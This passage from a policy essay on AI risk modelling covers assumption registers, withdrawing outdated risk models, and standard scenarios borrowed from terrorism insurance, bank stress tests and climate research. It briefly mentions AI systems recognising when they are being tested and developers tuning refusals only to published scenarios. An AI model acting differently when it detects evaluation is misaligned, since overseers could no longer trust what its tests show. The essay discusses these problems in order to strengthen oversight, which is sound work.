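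The EPA has a useful precedent for past decisions. A company applying for a permit sometimes finds, using a new model, that pollution in the area already exceeds the limit. If its plant would add a significant amount, the company cannot get a permit until it reduces that amount. If the plant would add very little, the permit can go ahead, but the state must still fix the existing violation. An AI regulator could similarly recalculate the risk from AI models already in use and require action where the new figure is over the limit. It would have fewer options for an AI model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are already public, because the developer cannot take them back.

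### One assumption from entry to withdrawal

The hospital example from earlier shows how the parts fit together. The analyst's 3% completion rate for clinical attacks was the product of three shares: 30% of attackers can break in, 25% can avoid detection and 40% can disable the backups. Writing *b* for the share who can disable the backups, expected harm per year is the $3.2 million from billing attacks plus the harm from two attempted clinical attacks at $150 million each:

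expected harm = $3.2m + 2 × (0.30 × 0.25 × b) × $150m = $3.2m + b × $22.5m

At 40%, this gives the original $12.2 million. The register entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | 40% of attackers with AI can disable the backups |
| Evidence | Expert estimates; no trial |
| Confidence | Low; plausible range 20% to 50% |
| Use A | Certifying that expected harm is below the regulator's $15 million cap |
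| Use A fails if | The true share is above 52% |
| Use B | Choosing network monitoring over staff training |
| Use B fails if | The true share is below 14% |
| Triggers | A trial result outside the plausible range; a real attack that disables backups at a similar hospital |
| Review due | Within six months, even without a trigger |

An outside evaluator then reports that a new AI system disabled the backups in 16 of 20 runs on a practice network. If the true share were 52%, a result that high would occur only about 1% of the time. The result is outside the plausible range, so both uses go under review at once. Under the interim rule, the regulator assumes that attackers always disable the backups. Expected harm becomes $25.7 million, and the regulator stops issuing certificates that rely on this risk model.

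The practice network had nobody defending it, so the hospital could reasonably argue that the trial exaggerated the danger. An independent reviewer repeats the trial with defenders present, and the AI system succeeds in 30 of 40 runs. At 75%, expected harm is about $20.1 million, well over the cap. The regulator withdraws the risk model for use A. It restores the model's "current" status for use B, because a higher share makes monitoring an even better choice. The regulator then searches the register for other hospitals whose certificates depend on the same assumption and recalculates their risk.

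If the owner only changed 40% to 75%, the risk model would still treat the three steps as independent. A second team proposes a replacement that estimates the success rate of whole attacks at 15%, compared with 5.6% from the old risk model with its corrected input. In 100 new runs of the whole attack, which neither team has seen, 12 succeed. That result is about 13 times as likely under the replacement as under the corrected original, so the replacement passes. The replacement also raises expected harm to $48.2 million, so correcting the input alone would have left most of the error in place.

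The trials still don't show how many criminals will attack or what an attack will cost. The replacement keeps the old model's assumptions about both, and these need their own entries.

### Events or a calendar

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. Jackson and colleagues warn that updating on a fixed schedule can leave a model out of date when things change quickly, and waste effort when nothing important has changed.

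The delay is easy to estimate. If an assumption can fail at any time and the owner reviews it every *T* months, the failure goes unnoticed for *T* ÷ 2 months on average. That is six months for a yearly review and 18 months for a review every three years, which is the longest the Clean Air Act allows between the EPA's modelling conferences. If triggers catch a share *d* of failures at once, the average delay is:

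average delay = (1 − d) × T ÷ 2

With yearly reviews and triggers that catch 70% of failures, the delay falls from six months to under two.

Relying on triggers alone would be risky, however. They work only if someone notices the event, reports it and accepts that it matters, and the person best placed to do so may work for the company whose AI model is in question. Without scheduled reviews, an unreported failure could stay hidden indefinitely. Scheduled reviews also catch slow changes in which no single event looks important, such as an improvement in attackers' skills.

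It is better to use both, and to make the calendar date an expiry date. If the owner has not shown by then that the assumptions still hold, the risk model automatically goes under review. With an ordinary review date, a busy owner can keep an old risk model by doing nothing. A suitable period would depend on the assumption. The price of a hospital's backup system may need checking every few years, but the abilities of AI attackers may need checking every few months.

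### Who would run it

Developers know their own AI systems best, and some workshop participants argued that developers should at least produce the baseline risk models. Outside evaluators would then test, challenge or extend these models using independent information. The participants also thought that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest researching random assignment of evaluators, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. But an auditor can only report that a risk model is out of date, and the developer can keep using the model unless a law or contract gives that finding some effect.

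A government institute could compare results across companies and run trials that need secret information. But it might struggle to get data, because companies hesitate to tell a government about problems that could lead to penalties. Aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect safety reports. Workshop participants cited that system as a model for a trusted third party, which they wanted to be independent of both government and industry. They also suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith before a fix is ready.

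In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by industry. Such a body could probably pay for specialists whom a government would struggle to hire, which matters because workshop participants worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation both have too few resources. The danger is that the companies funding the body would also benefit from lenient decisions. A compulsory levy would reduce this danger more than voluntary contributions would, because a company could not stop paying if the body withdrew a risk model the company wanted to keep. The body would still need outside authority to make companies comply.

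A regulator would have that authority. Transformer reported in December 2026 that three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them yet law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. If one passes, the regulator could do for AI risk models what the EPA does for air-quality models. But it would need explicit power to change a risk model's status quickly, because a refuted risk model could stay in use for years if every change required a new rule.

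Another possibility is a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the work of many independent research groups. This would suit the workshop's preference for several risk models over a single official one. But Jackson and colleagues note that the IPCC's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to press for low estimates. Reaching broad consensus is also slow, so a panel is better suited to comparing risk models every year or two than to withdrawing one within weeks.

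These options can be combined, and experience in other fields suggests dividing the work. Developers would own the risk models and keep the register, independent evaluators would investigate triggers, and a public authority would decide each risk model's status. Until such an authority exists, a developer could publish its register and agree in advance to accept an outside evaluator's decisions on withdrawal. This arrangement would be much weaker, because the developer could leave it when a decision became expensive to follow.

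### Speed, weaker standards and secrecy

An official procedure can be quick when it applies rules that already exist. The EPA reviewed requests for alternative models in about a month, but adopting AERMOD meant changing the rules and took five and a half years from proposal. Several generations of AI models would come and go in that time. An AI regulator could avoid repeating the long process for each risk model by consulting the public once on the triggers, statuses and interim rule, and then letting officials apply them. The public would have less say in individual decisions, so officials should have to publish their reasons and hear appeals afterwards.

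A developer that can revise its risk model quickly could also keep revising it until it gets the answer it wants. Frontier companies have already relaxed some of their safety commitments when revising their frameworks. One protection is to keep the limit separate from the risk model, so that changing how the hospital calculates its risk does not change the $15 million cap. Another is to let revisions that raise the estimated risk take effect immediately, but require those that lower it to pass the replacement test first. The developer should also publish the old and new results side by side, as the EPA did for its 96 invented sources.

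This makes it harder to correct a risk model that is too pessimistic, and such a model can force companies to pay for controls they don't need. ISC3's ninefold error at Lovett, for example, was an overestimate. Field measurements supported AERMOD, so its lower estimates in hilly areas were not a sign of bad faith. AI regulators will seldom have measurements that good, so they will find it harder to tell whether a lower estimate is a correction or an excuse. That is a reason to accept some excess caution, but also to fund trials that could confirm a developer's lower estimate.

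The last objection is that a public register would help attackers. An entry describing how AI can now disable a hospital's backups, and how often it succeeds, is close to a set of instructions. Workshop participants supported tiered disclosure, in which the public sees general findings while trusted technical bodies see detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact values, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere. In the hospital example, the public entry could state that an assumption about recovery from attacks had failed, and give the date from which the risk model could no longer support certification. The evaluator, the regulator and the hospitals would see the rest.

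Attackers can learn even from the short version that something is wrong with the backups. The regulator could delay publishing it while hospitals fix the problem, as software companies often do with security flaws. The delay should have a fixed limit, and the interim rule should apply from the first day. Otherwise the regulator could keep a refuted risk model in use without outsiders knowing.

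## Standard scenarios: what other fields have learned and what AI could use

Withdrawing outdated risk models would not make the remaining ones comparable, because each developer could still analyse different attacks. Standard scenarios, which an outside body sets for every assessor, would solve this problem. Terrorism insurers, bank supervisors and climate scientists have used them for years, with mixed results.

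### Pricing an attack that never happened

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, in which the federal government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims, but they had few terrorist attacks to learn from. Each year, the US Treasury therefore invents an attack and asks insurers, in a survey known as the data call, what they would have to pay.

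In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel, explode it over several data centres in Virginia, and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and the time until cloud service returns, which is at most 168 hours. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier scenario about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, for which the Treasury specified even the time of day and the wind direction.

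The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the insurers' estimates for the last two scenarios. Captive insurers are companies that other companies set up to insure themselves.

| Estimated insured losses | Newark scenario (2025) | Ashburn, Virginia scenario (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign insurers | $0.55bn | $5.6bn |
| Captive insurers | $0.41bn | $4.7bn |
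| Larger US insurers | $0.56bn | $4.2bn |
| Total | $1.5bn | $14.6bn |
| Federal government's share | $0.3bn | $4.8bn |

Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of the losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $300 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and $20 million of the rest, and the government would pay the other $80 million. The Treasury would later recover 140% of its payments through surcharges on commercial policies.

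The choice of scenario strongly affected which insurers needed federal help. In the Newark scenario, nearly all the federal money went to captive insurers and the larger US insurers received none. In the Ashburn scenario, where cyber losses made up almost nine tenths of the total, all three groups needed federal help. Someone who had seen only the Newark results might have concluded that the larger US insurers could manage without it.

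The data call leaves out several things that a full risk model would need. The Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is, exempts small insurers from the question, and leaves out liability claims, which by one estimate made up about 12% of the losses from the 2001 attacks. Each insurer also estimates losses only on its own policies, so the Treasury can add up the answers but, without a comparison exercise, cannot tell whether two insurers would reach the same figure for the same policy.

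The Federal Insurance Office has also tried the opposite arrangement, running simulated policies, based on data from about 60 insurers, through one commercial cyber risk modelling tool. It used three fixed events, including a ransomware attack on an email provider, and ran 10,000 simulations. Using one tool makes the results easy to compare, but a fault in the tool would affect them all.

### A data call for AI

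*Dark Speculation* makes the theoretical case for a similar exercise on frontier AI. Its authors divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios, so that more catastrophes move from unimagined to imagined, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The total loss over a period *t* is the sum of the losses *Z* from the *N* events that occur in it:

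X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Adding imagined events to the historical record can greatly change the estimate of expected losses. Suppose the record contains two AI incidents a year that cost $5 million each, so expected losses are $10 million a year. A team then writes three catastrophe scenarios, and underwriters estimate that each has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $4 billion. Each scenario adds $20 million, which raises the total to $70 million. If the underwriters had chosen 1 in 2,000 instead, the total would be only $16 million. The scenarios account for a risk that the record omits, but its estimated size depends on a probability that nobody can check.

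Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, repeating this process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. They also argue that the scenario writers should be independent of the underwriters. That independence would be especially useful for AI, because a developer that both writes the scenarios and estimates their harm could drop the ones that make its product look dangerous.

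In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the US government run such an exercise for AI, modelled on the terrorism data call. They point out that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They also argue that much of the insurers' knowledge would carry over, because a hospital or a bank loses roughly the same amount from an outage whether or not the attackers used AI.

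They accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than most terrorist attacks because it could be global or set off further catastrophes. The terrorism program already faces this problem. In one scenario, attacks on nuclear power plants caused losses of over $240 billion, more than twice the program's annual cap of $100 billion.

They also argue, less convincingly, that underwriting will calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The existing data call could correct only exaggerated estimates of an attack's cost, because insurers do not estimate its probability. An AI version would need those probabilities too, and insurers have no special experience in judging how often an AI system would help an attacker succeed. It would make more sense for insurers to estimate the harm from each successful attack, and for security experts and AI evaluators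 to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

### One recession for every bank

The Federal Reserve sets both the scenario and the risk models in its stress tests of large banks. Each year it publishes a hypothetical recession as paths for 28 economic variables, including unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates. In the severe scenario for 2025, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by a third and commercial property prices by 30%. The Fed put data from 22 banks into its own risk models and projected each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. Banks whose capital falls further in the test generally have to hold a larger buffer.

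Because the Fed applies the same recession and the same risk models to every bank, differences between the results come mainly from the banks' own loans, investments and income. That makes the results much easier to compare than value-at-risk figures, which each bank calculates in its own way. But the results can still be wrong. If the Fed's models underestimate credit card losses, for example, they will do so for every bank that issues cards.

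The results may also have become too predictable. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. Some of this correlation is harmless, because a bank's loans change little in a year and a reliable test should give similar results for similar loans. But losses under different scenarios in the 2014 test were also highly correlated, which suggests that the scenarios differed more in severity than in kind. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

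The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed why stress tests need varied scenarios. The bank failed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet subject to the stress test, but the test would probably have missed the problem. Interest rates fell in the severe scenarios of that period, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable.

The Fed has since moved towards more openness. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to make capital requirements less volatile. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its risk models in full and inviting comments on them and on the scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

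Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also helps banks prepare for the test. A bank could replace an investment that loses 10% in the published scenario with one that loses 2% in that scenario and 30% in a different crisis. Its test result would improve while its real risk increased. The Fed had previously kept many details secret partly for this reason. It also worried about a "model monoculture", in which all banks copy the Fed's risk models and share any faults in them.

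### How a high case became business as usual

Climate scientists fix the scenario but let each research group use its own climate model. In 2011, researchers published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra energy the gases would trap by then, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its designers assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. The researchers chose the four pathways to cover a wide range and did not assign probabilities to them.

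RCP8.5 became the usual high-emissions scenario partly for practical reasons. The organisers of the main comparison of climate models asked groups to run RCP8.5 and the much lower RCP4.5 first, so researchers studying floods or harvests had more data for these two than for the pathway between them. High emissions also make the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation. But many researchers described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which implied that it was the expected outcome without new policies.

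Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected to presenting RCP8.5 as "business as usual" in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100, when coal use appeared to have stopped growing. They wanted researchers to label RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case, but did not object to exploring extreme outcomes.

*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) defended the scenario. It found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. The match up to 2020 is weak evidence, because the four pathways had not yet diverged much. Other defenders argued more convincingly that warming itself could release additional carbon from soils and thawing permafrost. Someone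 planning a sea wall that must survive a bad outcome also has good reason to consider scenarios beyond the most likely one.

In 2021 the IPCC considered the likelihood of such high emissions low. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate model comparisons (CMIP7), judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. They replaced that scenario with a high case that has lower emissions.

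A standard scenario can therefore become outdated just as a risk model can, and someone needs the authority to withdraw it. Whether to withdraw it should depend on the use, as with the EPA's CALPUFF model. RCP8.5 is a poor forecast of emissions, but physicists can still use it to study how the climate responds to strong warming. An older study that used RCP8.5 to estimate how 3°C of warming affects harvests can also still inform a planner who expects 3°C later than RCP8.5 projects.

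### The dispute for AI

The case for standard scenarios in AI starts from how much companies' assessments differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that the risks, threat models and thresholds vary between developers' frameworks. An invented example shows how this can mislead a reader. Two developers could calculate these figures for the expected harm their AI systems add each year:

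| Scenario | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing of bank customers | $2m | $3m |
| Ransomware attacks on small companies | $6m | $4m |
| Attacks on hospitals' clinical systems | $12m | $5m |
| Total | $20m | $12m |

If A publishes only its phishing estimate and B publishes only its hospital estimate, A appears to pose less than half as much risk as B. If both must analyse all three scenarios, A's total is two thirds higher than B's. A may not have meant to deceive anyone. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, an essay from Future of Being Human, describes AI companies as surprisingly diligent in mapping risks, even though they prioritise different ones. But a developer that can choose its scenarios will always have a reason to prefer those that make its risk look low.

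Critics can object that a standard list would give every assessor the same blind spots, as the Fed's scenarios did by assuming falling interest rates. Using AI systems as simulated experts could make this worse. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that this practice is circular, because the systems supplying the estimates resemble the ones under assessment. If every assessor asked the same AI system about the same scenario, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the estimates were right.

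Developers could also train their AI systems to refuse the requests in a published scenario without making them refuse similar requests that are just as dangerous. This would improve the systems' results much more than their safety. Participants in the workshop worried about companies gaming benchmarks and about AI systems recognising when someone is testing them.

The most fundamental objection is that no list can cover a general-purpose technology. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can usually specify the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of frontier AI, and that even in cybersecurity, well-established catalogues of attacks give only partial coverage. They know of no equivalent catalogue for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. A standard list might therefore contain mostly cyber scenarios because those are the easiest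 to write, and companies might then neglect the other risks.

These are strong reasons not to treat a standard list as complete, but they do not show that having no list is better. Assessors who choose their own scenarios have blind spots too, and readers cannot compare their results. The ASSURANCE teams analysed 11 shared scenarios alongside their own. AI developers could do the same, and the body in charge of the list could add the best of the developers' scenarios to the next year's version. A good result on the shared scenarios should never be enough to certify an AI system as safe.

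### The same scenario, several risk models

Participants in the 2026 workshop were moving towards agreement that the field will need several risk models, and that this is an advantage. One reason is that different decisions need different designs. A regulator deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit needs a risk model that is clear around that limit, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that represents how each safeguard interrupts an attack. Jackson and colleagues warn that using one model for both could distort the results.

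Another reason is that nobody knows which structure is right. Suppose three teams estimate the annual harm from the same hospital scenario, each with a differently built risk model:

| How the team estimates success | No new safeguard | With network monitoring | With staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, assumed independent | $9m | $5m | $8m |
| Separate steps, assumed to be linked | $30m | $16m | $26m |
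| The whole attack at once | $75m | $40m | $70m |

The estimates of harm without a safeguard differ by a factor of eight, but monitoring reduces harm more than training does in all three. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the ranking of options can matter more for a decision than agreement on the amounts. The government could reasonably pay for monitoring now.

Checking compliance with a cap is harder. The three estimates average $38 million, so the hospitals would pass if the cap were $40 million. But one team's estimate is nearly twice that cap, and nobody has shown that it is wrong, so a regulator should not rely on the average alone. It could use the highest credible estimate until a trial of whole attacks shows which assumption is closest to the truth.

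The comparison is informative because the scenario is fixed. If the teams had also chosen different hospitals and attackers, nobody could tell whether the gap between $9 million and $75 million came from the risk models or from the attacks. Fixing the risk model as well, as the Fed does, would remove the gap without showing which estimate was right. The climate scientists' arrangement is therefore better for AI to copy.

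Even then, teams with very different designs may produce results in different forms, so they need to agree on what to report. Jackson and colleagues suggest that teams could also share components, such as a list of an attacker's steps. This would save work and make comparison easier, but a step missing from the list would be missing from every risk model. It would be safer to standardise the scenario description and the form of the results, and leave the calculation to each team.

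### Reserved and rotating scenarios

The Treasury has used a new terrorism scenario every year since at least 2020, which makes it hard for insurers to prepare for a particular attack. It also makes trends hard to identify from the results. Estimated losses rose from $1.5 billion in the 2025 data call to $14.6 billion in 2026, but the two scenarios were so different that the increase does not show that insurers had become more exposed.

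An AI programme could keep a few core scenarios unchanged for several years to measure trends, and replace the rest annually. It could also hold some scenarios in reserve and reveal one to a developer only after the developer had submitted its risk model. The developer would then have a short time to analyse the scenario. Outside evaluators could test the AI system's safeguards on the same scenario. A developer that had prepared only for the published scenarios would probably do worse on the reserved ones.

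Suppose the organisers have 20 reserved scenarios, and a developer's safeguards would fail in four of them. If the organisers pick three at random, the chance that they miss all four weaknesses is:

(16 ÷ 20) × (15 ÷ 19) × (14 ÷ 18) ≈ 49%

With six scenarios, the chance of missing a serious weakness falls to 21%. If the organisers instead use three new scenarios each year and the developer fixes nothing, it falls to 7% after three years. A small annual sample can therefore find most serious weaknesses eventually, but a dangerous AI system could be in use for years before the tests reveal the problem. The organisers should therefore use more reserved scenarios before a release than in later annual checks.

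Secrecy has drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot criticise a badly written scenario before the organisers use it, and each scenario loses its value once developers have seen it. The organisers should publish used scenarios, at least in general terms, so that others can check whether they were fair. Keeping a scenario secret also does not stop an AI system from recognising that it is in a test.

### A template

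The template below has seven fields. Its last column fills them in for a cyber scenario, in deliberately general terms that leave out the steps of the attack.

| Field | What it has to settle | Example: criminals shut down hospitals' clinical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | Who attacks, with what experience and money | Groups of three to five people with experience of online fraud but not of advanced hacking; up to $50,000 each |
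| AI system and access | Which system, on what date, with which tools | The most capable AI system on public sale on 1 January 2027, through ordinary paid accounts, with the tools the developer supplies |
| Safeguards | Which protections apply and whether attackers can get round them | The developer's normal refusals and account monitoring; attackers may open new accounts |
| Defenders' response | How well defended the targets are and how they react | 1,000 hospitals with typical current defences; staff respond to attacks, but hospitals buy no new protection during the year |
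| Period | When attacks can begin and how long they can last | Attacks that begin in 2027, each lasting up to 60 days |
| Baseline without AI | What the attackers would have instead | The same groups with search engines and existing criminal tools, but no generative AI |
| Harm measure | Which harm counts, and in what units | Outages of clinical systems lasting over 24 hours; cost in 2026 dollars, with deaths reported separately |

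The "AI system" field covers tools as well as the model, because a model that can run programs may be far more useful to an attacker than the same model in a chat window. Assessors should also repeat the calculation with the safeguards switched off. The difference between the results shows how much the conclusion depends on those safeguards, which matters if users bypass them.

The choice of baseline can substantially change the measured uplift. In the earlier hospital example, expected harm was $5.0 million a year without AI and $12.2 million with it, an uplift of $7.2 million. Suppose the developer compares its new AI system with an existing one that raises expected harm to $10 million. The uplift is now only $2.2 million. If the limit on uplift were $3 million per release, a series of releases could raise expected harm from $5.0 million to $7.5 million, then $10 million, then $12.2 million,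 and each would pass. Measuring every release against a fixed baseline without AI prevents this, though analysts may eventually have to take that baseline from the control groups in uplift trials.

The template deliberately leaves assessors to estimate how many groups would attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would cause. If the organisers fixed those numbers too, the results would agree only because the organisers had supplied the answer. Every assessor should report the three estimates separately, with ranges, as well as the total, so that readers can see whether two assessors disagree about the attackers, the AI system or the damage.

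Each scenario also needs a label and an expiry date. The label should identify the scenario as either a typical case or a deliberately severe one, since the trouble with RCP8.5 began when people presented a high case as the expected one. In the hospital example, the organisers might need to replace the AI system specified in the scenario within months, while the description of hospitals' defences could last a year or more. When they change a field, they should ask assessors to analyse the old and new versions side by side once, so that people can tell a change in risk from a change in the scenario.

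### A common hazard scale

An unsigned policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a different kind of standard, a scale of hazard levels for AI with required safeguards for each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy's national laboratories would set the levels with federal defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

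The paper takes its models from nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and biosafety levels depend on how dangerous an organism is and how it spreads. Both scales measure hazard rather than risk, so they are a sensible way to decide which safeguards to require, but they do not show how much risk remains once those safeguards are in place.

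AI has no obvious equivalent of a quantity of radioactive material. Training compute looked like one, but developers can now reach the same capability with far less of it. Standard scenarios could help fill this gap. The agencies could set an AI system's hazard level by its estimated harm in the scenarios with the safeguards switched off. They could then check the required safeguards by repeating the calculation with them on. If two risk models put the same AI system at different levels, the agencies could apply the stricter level until they resolved the disagreement.

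Real incidents would be a useful check on the lower levels, where there will be enough to learn from. The highest levels would describe catastrophes that have not happened, so the agencies would still depend on scenarios and expert judgement for those. The paper proposes that the agencies publish the levels and a plan for putting them into practice within six months. It sets no date for revising the levels, so the scale could become as outdated as California's compute threshold.
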